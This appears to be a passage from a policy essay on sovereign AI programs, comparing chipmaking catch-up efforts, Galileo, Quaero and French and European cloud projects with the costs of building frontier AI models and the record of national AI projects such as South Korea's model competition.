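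The government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen ($11 billion) by 2025, and that November it set out plans to raise the total to about 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion) by March 2028. In February 2026 Rapidus raised another 268 billion yen, 100 billion of it from the government and the rest from private companies.

Rapidus is trying to do in five years what took TSMC three decades. Japan's most advanced processor factories had stopped at about 40 nanometers, so the company is skipping several generations on which its engineers might have learned. ITRI, by contrast, started with an old process and improved it. Rapidus hopes to win customers who want small batches quickly, whom TSMC's huge factories serve less well. Making a working transistor is much easier than running a factory with a good yield. The first real evidence of success would be large orders from companies that could use TSMC.

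### What a country without access would lack

Samsung and Taiwan's chipmakers could learn from foreign firms and sell to foreign customers. A country would lose both advantages if the leaders in AI barred it from their models and chips. It could still get long-term funding, which any rich government can supply, and it might still find a niche.

The country would not lose all the know-how, because engineers could still bring some home from American laboratories, as they did to Korea and Taiwan. But it could not buy the best processors for training, and might end up in a position like SMIC's. The country's developers could get further with older hardware by spending more time and money, but would fall behind again with each new generation. SMIC also relied on machines it bought before the controls tightened, which is a reason for a government to acquire chips and training while it can.

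Foreign customers provided revenue and a real test of quality, which CII's public buyers in France had not provided. A barred country could still sell AI models to others that wanted a supplier outside the United States and China, and the June 2026 directive probably increased their number. But the country would have to compete with free open-weight models, whereas Samsung sold chips during a shortage.

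American companies helped these chipmakers partly because they benefited. RCA earned license fees, Texas Instruments got cheap production, and designers without factories needed TSMC. The US government also regarded South Korea and Taiwan as Cold War allies. A middle power could try to make itself similarly useful to the leading AI developers, for instance by supplying data centers, components or specialized models. That might secure access to their best systems, but it would also tie the country more closely to the companies that a sovereign AI program is supposed to make it less dependent on.

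## Navigation, search and cloud: Galileo, Quaero and Gaia-X

South Korean and Taiwanese firms made chips to sell them. European governments have also paid to duplicate digital services that their citizens could already use, often for free. They feared that a foreign owner might switch a service off, degrade it or hand its data to another government. Many sovereign AI projects now have the same motive. Europe's attempts include a satellite navigation system that billions of phones use and two cloud companies with combined sales of €8 million in 2014.

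### Galileo

GPS is a satellite navigation system that belongs to the US military. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock, it could find its location from three satellites. But a phone's clock is not accurate enough, because an error of a millionth of a second changes each distance by 300 meters. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, which requires a fourth satellite.

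This gave Washington a simple way to degrade the service. Until May 2000 the military added small timing errors to the civilian signal that its own receivers could remove. The errors could put civilian users off by about 100 meters. President Clinton ended the practice, but the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a chosen region, for example by jamming the civilian signal. As with Plan Calcul, the original grievance faded before Europe had spent most of the money. But this time the United States could still deny the service, and the only alternative was a decaying Russian system.

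The European Commission proposed a move into satellite navigation in 1994. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009), officials wanted an independent system that would be profitable and the most advanced in the world. American officials objected, partly because an enemy could use Galileo while the United States was jamming GPS. In 2004 the two sides agreed on signals that would let the American military jam Galileo's open service without jamming its own encrypted GPS signal. They also agreed on a common civilian signal, so that a cheap receiver could use both systems. Europe thus gained some bargaining power 18 months before the first Galileo test satellite reached orbit.

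Russia and China wanted independence from GPS for the same reason. Russia's GLONASS, a Soviet design, had a full set of 24 satellites in 1995, but by 2001 fewer than ten still worked because Moscow had not paid to replace the others. Russia rebuilt the system and had global coverage again in 2011. China began its own system, BeiDou, in 1994. A retired Chinese officer later said that the military had lost GPS signals while test-firing missiles near Taiwan in 1996. China joined the Galileo program in 2004, but Europe kept it out of the secure service. China completed BeiDou's global coverage in 2020. None of the four systems has driven out another, since all are funded by governments and don't depend on sales.

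The Commission originally expected Galileo to need no public subsidy after 2007. Under its plan, a private consortium would pay at least two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, then operate the system and recover the money from users. But GPS was free, so nobody could predict what anyone would pay for Galileo. The consortium would also have had to take responsibility for satellites that the European Space Agency (ESA) had designed, with a new type of atomic clock that nobody had tested in space. If the system failed, the consortium would have faced claims from victims, and no insurance existed for that risk.

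The two remaining bidders offered to merge in 2005, and officials agreed, which ended the competition. Governments then delayed the work for months by arguing over where to put the control centers. The delay and the compromise, which added control stations, cost €103 million. Talks with the merged consortium stalled in early 2007, and the European Union decided to pay for everything. The European Court of Auditors compared the estimates before and after.

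| | Estimate in 2000 | Estimate in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | €80 million | €80 million |
| Development and testing | €1,100 million | €2,100 million |
| Deployment | €2,150 million | €3,400 million |
| Total | €3,330 million | €5,580 million |
| Public share of total | €1,800 million | €5,580 million |
| System ready | 2008 | 2013 |

The first development budget contained no reserve, although space programs typically need one of 10 to 40 percent. The second set of figures was also optimistic. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that French national auditors later expected Galileo to cost about $11 billion by 2020. That total covers everything since 1994 and probably includes some running costs. The open service began in 2016, eight years late.

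By October 2026, Europe had launched 34 of its 38 first-generation Galileo satellites and ordered 16 second-generation ones, which should start launching in 2028, according to ESA (2026). More than five billion smartphone users receive the signals, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). Galileo has offered a more precise service since January 2023, and a newer feature adds a digital signature that helps receivers detect fake signals, according to GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentification service now operational*.

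Galileo is a technical success. ESA, which designed it, calls it the most precise satellite navigation system in the world, and the EU's auditors concluded in 2021 that Europe had succeeded technologically. It failed commercially by the standard of the original plan, because the users who were supposed to repay investors never had to pay. Supporters argue that the benefits to the wider economy justify the cost, but the auditors found that nobody knows how large those benefits are, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

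Galileo's strategic result is good but incomplete. It has an encrypted service for police, emergency services and armed forces, who would need it most if GPS failed, but the EU's space agency was still preparing this service for initial operation in mid-2026 (EUSPA, 2026). Europe also depended on others for launches. It lost the use of Russia's Soyuz rocket after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and bought launches from the American company SpaceX in 2024. This dependence slowed the program but did not interrupt the service, because the satellites already in orbit kept working. Britain helped to pay for Galileo but lost its role in the encrypted service when it left the EU. It studied a system of its own, which might have cost up to £5 billion, and dropped the idea in 2020. A government that relies on a regional AI model could face the same risk if it fell out with its partners.

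### Quaero

President Jacques Chirac promoted Quaero, a Franco-German search engine, as an answer to American dominance of the internet, though hardly anyone feared that Google would stop answering French searches. Participants first discussed spending €1 billion to €2 billion over five years, but by 2006 the plan was for €400 million. Germany left in December 2006 because it doubted that the project could ever challenge Google. "The French wanted a search engine. We wanted something else," a German ministry spokesperson said, according to the Mail & Guardian.

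The French kept the name Quaero and worked on indexing photos and videos as well as text, while the German project, Theseus, concentrated on analyzing text (AFP, 2006). The European Commission cleared €120 million in German aid for Theseus (CORDIS, *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project*) and €99 million in French aid for Quaero (The Register, 2008). Over five years, the French aid was about €20 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Google's 2008 research and development spending.

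Quaero ended in 2013. Its members had developed tools for speech recognition, translation and image search, but no search engine that competed with Google. The software maker Dassault Systèmes had bought Exalead, a French search company in the consortium, in 2010 and used its technology mainly for business customers. Quaero therefore had some technical success as research, but it did nothing to reduce Europe's dependence on Google.

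Quaero lacked a clear leader, according to Works in Progress. With one, it might have produced a working search engine, but probably not a competitive one. Google learned which results people clicked on in every search, so it kept improving while its rivals were still building their engines. It was also free, so a European engine would have had to be better to give anyone a reason to switch.

### Cloudwatt and Numergy

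France next tried to create a domestic cloud provider because ministers worried that American law could give the US government access to data that French ministries and firms stored with American providers. The government set aside €150 million for a single company, but the firms involved could not agree, so it split the money between two rivals, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which both started in 2012. Orange and Thales owned most of Cloudwatt. Numergy's main shareholder was the telecommunications company SFR, alongside Bull, the computer maker that had absorbed Plan Calcul's champion.

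The French state put €75 million each into Cloudwatt and Numergy, and private partners promised each company another €150 million, according to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*. The two companies forecast combined sales of nearly €1 billion in 2017. In 2014, Cloudwatt sold €2 million of services and Numergy sold €6 million, with most of Numergy's revenue coming from SFR. These sales figures come from *Sovereign cloud should it be a matter of state*, a blog post by Cloud Temple, a French company that sells competing services.

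The servers worked, so technology was not the main problem. Amazon had been renting out computing power since 2006, and it kept cutting prices and adding services. The French companies offered a plainer product, and the state invested in them but evidently bought very little from them. Because there were two of them, neither reached an efficient size.

France at least withdrew early, in March 2015, when the companies had spent less than half of the public money. Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020, and SFR absorbed Numergy. The project failed commercially and strategically, but it cost taxpayers a tiny fraction of what Concorde did because the state had taken only a one-third share and was willing to leave.

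Two of the parent companies then turned to American software. Thales formed a venture with Google, and Orange formed one with Microsoft and the consulting firm Capgemini. In both, French-controlled companies run the American software in French data centers. This protects data from foreign demands better than a contract with an American provider does, and customers get a product they already know. But the ventures depend on the American companies for updates, so a long cutoff would still hurt them.

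### Gaia-X

Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, presented Gaia-X in 2019, and France joined the following year. Newspapers described it as Europe's answer to Amazon and Microsoft, but the organizers soon settled on the more modest goal of writing common rules instead of building data centers. The rules would let customers combine services from many smaller providers and move between them. The organizers set up a nonprofit association in Brussels with 11 German and 11 French founding members.

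By 2021, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had joined Gaia-X, as had the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies with headquarters in Europe could sit on the board, but the others could help draft the standards. Admitting them was reasonable for a standards body, since rules that ignored the largest providers would have covered little of the market. It made much less sense to those who had wanted a European competitor, and Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in protest that November.

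Gaia-X now publishes technical rules and software that checks whether a provider meets them. Its labels show customers where a service stores data and whose law applies. The strictest label is meant for services whose data foreign governments cannot access. Some industries have used the rules to build data-sharing networks, such as Catena-X for carmakers and their suppliers.

These tools work, so Gaia-X is a modest technical success. The commercial test hardly applies, because Gaia-X does not sell cloud services. It has achieved little strategically. By industry estimates, European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed near that level. Gaia-X did not cause the fall, but its labels can only help customers find European services that already exist.

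Until 2025, many buyers saw the risk of losing a cloud service as theoretical. That year the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not cut off service to the court itself. Customers in Europe took the threat more seriously afterward, so Cloudwatt might have had a better chance if it had started ten years later.

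### Why Galileo lasted

Galileo survived despite poor management. The European Court of Auditors found that nobody was firmly in charge and that governments had delayed decisions to protect their own industries. Quaero and the French cloud projects had similar quarrels on much smaller budgets.

A more important reason is that Galileo's target hardly changed. People wanted to know their position to within a few meters in 2000, and they still wanted that in 2016. Anyone can also check a navigation system's accuracy against a surveyed point on the ground, so the program did not need sales to prove its quality. If a search engine or cloud service had arrived eight years late, customers would have expected much more than the original plan had promised.

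Users did not have to choose Galileo over GPS either, because modern receivers combine signals from both. The extra satellites help in city streets where buildings block part of the sky. The EU also requires new smartphones sold in its market to use Galileo, which costs manufacturers little because the same chip handles several systems. Quaero, by contrast, would have required people to change their habit of searching with Google.

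Once taxpayers covered the whole cost, Galileo no longer had to win paying users every year. A government can afford this for navigation because a satellite signal costs the same however many phones receive it.

A backup for a foreign service is best seen as insurance. Suppose the backup costs €1 billion a year and losing the foreign service would cost €50 billion. If the backup could fully replace the service, it would be worth buying when the chance of a cutoff is above 2 percent a year. If it could replace only 40 percent of what the service does, the chance would have to be above 5 percent. A good backup also makes a cutoff less likely, because the foreign government would gain less from one. This makes the policy hard to evaluate afterward, since years without a cutoff could mean either that the backup deterred one or that nobody had planned one.

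### AI projects that resemble Galileo or Quaero

The closest AI equivalent to Galileo is a model that a government keeps running at home for defined tasks and does not need to sell. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing center released with open weights in 2025. A government can also host a foreign open-weight model on domestic machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this, along with negotiating guarantees of access and developing models jointly with other countries.

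These fallbacks are weaker than the models they would replace, whereas Galileo is as good as GPS. How much that matters depends on the task. An office that translates letters or summarizes case files will need much the same thing in five years, so a model that does the work well now will probably still be adequate. In cybersecurity, however, the standard rises whenever attackers get better models. This exception matters because cybersecurity was the issue behind the American restrictions of June 2026.

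In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, with leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models in six or seven. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

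Projects that promise to match the leading general-purpose models are more like Quaero. In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to develop domestic models and set a target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance, so the target rises as those models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, or at least 32-fold over five years. By comparison, Galileo's cost estimate rose by 68 percent in seven years, which Europeans regarded as a scandal.

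Some companies are partly like both. The French developer Mistral offers a consumer chatbot that competes with free American ones, as Quaero would have competed with Google. It also sells models that businesses run on their own machines, and those customers have a reason to accept slightly weaker performance in exchange for control. New state-backed data centers are more like Cloudwatt, because they need customers who could rent the same chips elsewhere.

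Even a project like Apertus differs from Galileo because every answer from an AI model uses compute. If a national fallback model normally handled 5 percent of a country's requests, it would need 20 times as much capacity when foreign services stopped. The government would have to keep chips in reserve, take them from other users or decide in advance which hospitals and ministries came first. Phones use Galileo all the time, so faults are found quickly, but a model kept only for emergencies could fail when people need it. Ministries could reduce that risk by using the fallback model for some of their routine work.

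## What reaching the AI frontier costs

A government that wants only a fallback model can start from published weights and spend most of its money on chips to run them. One that wants to match the frontier also has to develop the model. Public debate about the cost of development usually focuses on the final training run, the long computation that sets the released model's parameters. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute and money behind AI models. By those estimates, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Many middle powers could afford such a sum alone.

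*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, argues for joint development by comparing training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model, and each could then run it as much as it needed. The analogy is sound, but developing a model also includes the work before the final training run.

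### Why the quoted price of a model is too low

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data with other models and train models they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The paper estimates that the share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

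The prices that commentators quote for Chinese models usually cover only this last step. An outsider can work out such a price from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a run takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips reach a quarter of that speed and rent for $2 an hour, the run needs 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. At MiniMax's ratio, the R&D compute behind the model would cost about $30 million, and at Z.ai's about $55 million. Salaries and the cost of serving customers are extra. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and took in $53 million. Z.ai spent $312 million in six months and took in $27 million.

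A follower may also spend less because another company has already paid for the exploration. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That would help explain why MiniMax could put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent without its video models, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A sovereign program could save money this way only while the leading companies sell access to their best models. If Washington restricted those models, the program would lose these savings just when its sponsors most wanted an alternative.

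### What the leaders spend

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure alone in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

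Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, also shows how far ahead a leading company commits its spending. The total depends on what one counts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts last as long as 20 years, so none of these totals converts easily into a yearly cost.

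Customers now cover much of this cost. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. A new champion would face similar development costs without that income, so its sponsors should expect to pay nearly all of them for several years.

Data centers account for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic's recent deals cost somewhat more per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for a little over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lent $15.2 billion for buildings that will hold 1.43 gigawatts. Together, the chips and buildings cost roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

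The same deals suggest that state backing could lower a champion's borrowing costs. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic deploys more of these chips, promised to absorb most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the part without a guarantee, which is also last in line for repayment, pays 8.5 percent. A government could give its champion a similar guarantee. But Anthropic expects to pay its rent from sales, and if the champion had few customers, taxpayers would probably have to honor the guarantee.

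### Leicht's estimate

Leicht's June 2026 essay contains the most detailed public estimate of what a middle-power frontier developer would cost. The European Union, Canada and Australia, with room for other sponsors, would spend about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI companies | 25 | Near their current valuations |
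| About 3 million chips, with data centers | 275–300 | The planned compute of one large American developer, at a higher price |
| Electricity and grid | 13 | 3 for electricity, 10 for grid and generation |
| Rented compute until the data centers open | 25 | Prices in a tight rental market |
| Staff | 65 | Pay that matches American developers, in cash |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding help for the first 18 months |
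| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | 80 | Judgment about political resistance |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Leicht describes these as informed guesses and warns that the chip and data center figures "might be off by a lot." Those figures are fairly consistent with Epoch AI's. The 3 million chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, about an eighth of it for cooling and other overheads. At $38–45 billion per gigawatt of server capacity, the rest would cost about $165–240 billion. Leicht has therefore allowed a premium of at least $35 billion for inexperience and for entering a crowded market.

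Leicht's $65 billion estimate for staff looks too high. Its four components (founders, senior researchers, technical staff and compensation for the shares that recruits would give up) add up to $62.5 billion. Leicht allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5–8 million a year they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. The other 3,000 technical staff would receive an average of $3.3 million a year. If they accepted $1 million a year, their total cost would fall from $40 billion to $12 billion.

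Leicht's four-year electricity budget of about $3 billion looks too low. Using the American prices and typical utilization in Epoch AI's cost model, a 5-to-6-gigawatt program would spend about that much every year at full capacity. The $25 billion for rented compute would last 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for a data center belonging to SpaceX. The $3 billion for foreign AI agents comes to about $1 million per technical employee, but finding a seller may be the harder problem. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

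The $80 billion for political compensation has the least evidence behind it. It would fund lower electricity prices, payments to regions that host data centers, and dividends for people the project harms. Governments might spend some of this money anyway, so an accountant could reasonably exclude it. Without it, the estimate is $406–431 billion.

A larger doubt is whether the project would have enough compute. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The middle-power project would therefore take four years to build what each leader was expected to have within six months of Leicht's essay. Leicht answers that the project would have few customers at first, so it could devote more of its chips to research. That advantage is limited, because Anthropic already put about 60 percent of its 2025 compute spending into R&D, and OpenAI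 expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027.

The estimate also covers only four years, but data centers wear out. Epoch AI puts the full cost of a gigawatt of servers at $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. That rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Keeping Leicht's project at a constant size would therefore cost around $37–45 billion a year.

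Governments could recover some of the money. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents one of its data centers to Anthropic, and a failed champion could do the same. Concorde's sponsors had nothing comparable to sell. Leicht also points out that the governments would own the developer. Tully reports that investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8–2.0 trillion at its listing, so even a much less successful company could repay the public. But that valuation depends on Anthropic's customers, and a champion would have to win its own.

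### What governments have committed

The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, less than a twentieth of Leicht's total, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* Its five planned "gigafactories" would each hold a little over 100,000 chips, together about a sixth of Leicht's 3 million. The largest American cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Leicht's four-year budget in less than nine months.

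A rival would need to spend less than the American figure, because those companies also build capacity for advertising, ordinary cloud customers and billions of users. Leicht's total is affordable at about $125 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht compares it to Germany's special debt packages. European governments could find the money if they thought the danger serious enough, but their commitments so far suggest that they don't.

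### A flat budget and a growing bill

Governments often set budgets several years at a time, but the cost of a frontier training run rises every year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the rate at 3.5-fold. Epoch's other estimates imply a similar rate. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so the cost should grow about 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4-fold.

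If the cost of a run grows by a factor of g each year, a flat budget that pays for one run today will pay for 1/gᵗ of a run after t years. With g = 3.5, it covers 29 percent of a run after one year, 8 percent after two and 2 percent after three. At the older rate, it would still cover 7 percent after three years. Poleg's chart implies slower growth, about twofold a year since GPT-4, which would leave 12 percent after three years. It is hard to tell which rate is right because the leading American developers have disclosed little about their recent runs. At any of these rates, a flat budget becomes too small to compete at the frontier within one parliamentary term.

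It would do much better at producing a fallback model. After three years, chip improvements alone would let the same budget pay for today's training run about three times over, and better software would lower the cost further.

The cost of reaching the frontier may also start to grow more slowly. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the industry partly because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips. Once the two companies use most of those chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require more than doubling the industry's investment, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If the cost of a frontier training run grew only 1.5-fold a year, a budget that covers one run today would still cover 30 percent of one in three years. A government might reasonably wait for such a slowdown, but it would risk the leaders gaining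 an advantage in the meantime that later spending could not overcome.

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and at the current rate the cost of a frontier training run rises about fourteenfold in that time. If a program sized its data centers for the frontier on the day of approval, they would be far too small by the time they opened.

### What overruns would add

Leicht's estimate contains no reserve for overruns. Of the more than 16,000 large projects in Bent Flyvbjerg's data, only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, according to *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner. After inflation, the average cost overrun was 73 percent for IT projects, 62 percent for buildings and 60 percent for aerospace. Galileo's 68 percent increase was therefore ordinary, while Concorde, whose cost more than tripled, was unusually bad.

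If everything in Leicht's estimate overran by the average for IT projects, the total would rise to about $840–885 billion. This is probably too pessimistic, because the project would buy finished chips at a market price instead of developing them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* attributes about two thirds of a data center's capital cost to IT hardware. If only the remaining third overran, by the 62 percent typical of buildings, the project would cost about $55 billion more than estimated. Chip prices can also rise, and the rental price of AI chips went up by about 30 percent in early 2026.

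The averages hide a small number of very large overruns. About 18 percent of the IT projects exceeded their budgets by at least half, and those projects had an average overrun of 447 percent. An overrun of that size would raise the cost of Leicht's project to $2.7 trillion, though its sponsors would surely cancel it before then. The realistic risk is that a program spends several hundred billion dollars and never trains a competitive model.

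More encouragingly, solar power projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran their budgets by only 1 percent on average, and wind farms by 13 percent. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute these low overruns to building the same unit many times. Data centers are partly similar, since they consist of thousands of identical server racks. A consortium could benefit by copying one proven design at every site, but it would lose some of that benefit if each member government insisted on its own site and suppliers, as Galileo's sponsors did with the control centers.

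### Permission to buy the chips

At the same two-thirds share, Leicht's project would spend about $195 billion on hardware, most of it designed by American companies, and the US government could block the sale. Changing suppliers would not remove the problem. Forlini reports that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, all American companies. China's alternative is much weaker. A data center that Huawei built with its own chips in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

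Leicht thinks Washington could easily block the project, since it has the legal powers and there are plenty of American buyers for the chips. A government that had restricted its best models would have little reason to let foreigners buy the chips needed to reproduce them. But Nvidia wants many customers and has influence in Washington, and American officials might not take a European project seriously enough to stop it.

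The US government may also charge for permission to export chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* describes how the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent cut. A quarter of $195 billion would be about $49 billion. But middle powers cannot assume that they would get the same terms. Leicht explains that Washington sells to China partly to discourage it from developing its own chips, a worry it does not have about allies. The United States could therefore end up selling chips to China while refusing to sell them to its allies.

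Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield," in which the coalition would threaten to withhold things that American chip companies need, including ASML's lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea or Japan joined, memory. Memory would make the threat much stronger. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, and South Korean firms make much of it. But Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join. The coalition would also use up its best leverage on protecting the project instead of negotiating lasting access to American models.

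Even with a license, the project would have to wait for compute. Axios reports that record spending is still not buying enough to meet demand, and the leading developers have reserved capacity years ahead. If the project stockpiled chips early, as SMIC did with its machines, it would get about a third of the chip performance that the same money would buy three years later.

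## The record of sovereign AI programs so far

No government has yet tried anything on the scale of Leicht's plan. Most have bought chips or adapted a foreign model, and fewer have trained their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the fullest count. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months.

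### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project if a government has backed it through a documented instrument and made a material contribution. The project must have been announced or active since December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CNAS leaves out the United States and China, pure regulation and most research grants. It accepts weaker evidence from governments that do not publish their budgets.

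Each project counts once, so a $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town has the same weight as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. The investment totals are also imprecise because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and actual spending. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that, by these totals, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90 percent. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

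Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. In the first half of 2026, infrastructure rose to 80 percent of new projects. Most of these governments are therefore buying equipment, and Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Only the model projects resemble sponsoring a champion, and many of those only in part. Developers disclosed which existing model they started from in 25 of about 63 model projects, and in 14 of those it was Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned Llama, training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, such as texts in the national language.

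CNAS counts 21 projects that trained a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. It puts their share of model projects at about 40 percent, although 21 out of 63 is a third. The higher figure probably excludes projects that don't disclose their method. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, which is a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3.

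Part of the growth comes from fear that foreign companies will stop releasing the open models these programs build on. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* says that Meta has judged its newest model unsuitable for open release, and that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the main Chinese models used as a base, is signaling a similar change. A government can keep using the Llama or Qwen weights it has, but it may not get newer versions.

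### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has run the most ambitious open competition. Its science ministry launched the contest in June 2025 with the goal of reaching 95 percent of the leading models' performance. It planned to start with five teams and eliminate some at each stage until two remained. This kept several firms competing, an approach consistent with the studies of Chinese manufacturing, while reducing the number that had to share the ministry's processors.

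In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, and NC AI, which belongs to a game developer. Naver's model had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen, which conflicted with the project's requirement for independent technology. The ministry then ran another selection to fill a vacancy and admitted a startup, Motif Technologies.

The four teams submitted new models for the second evaluation in August. The ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of ability), 35 for expert judgment and 25 for users' experience. Part of the benchmark score came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent company compiles from many tests. The users included 185 members of the public whom the ministry picked by lot from about 1,400 applicants. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives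 the four scores.

| Developer | Model | Index score | Share of Motif 3's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 100% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 79% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 74% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 66% | Advanced |

The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the best model on this measure. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had done less well on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry's own scores were close, with the top and bottom teams 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert evaluation and 5 in the user evaluation. A different team came first in each category. Motif filed an objection and asked for its detailed scores. Some critics suspected that developers had tuned their models to the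 tests, but the testing company told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorization.

The decision is defensible, because a ministry that wants hospitals and factories to use a model should care about more than test results. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage's model was connected to Daum, a web portal. But an impression of usability is much easier to dispute than the share of chips that work, which Taiwan could use to judge its first factory. A Korean academic quoted in *How to Run the Third Evaluation* (Seo, 2026) proposed measuring response times, running costs and results in real workplaces instead. He also wanted the foreign index to count for no more than 30 percent, so that public money would not be spent on climbing it.

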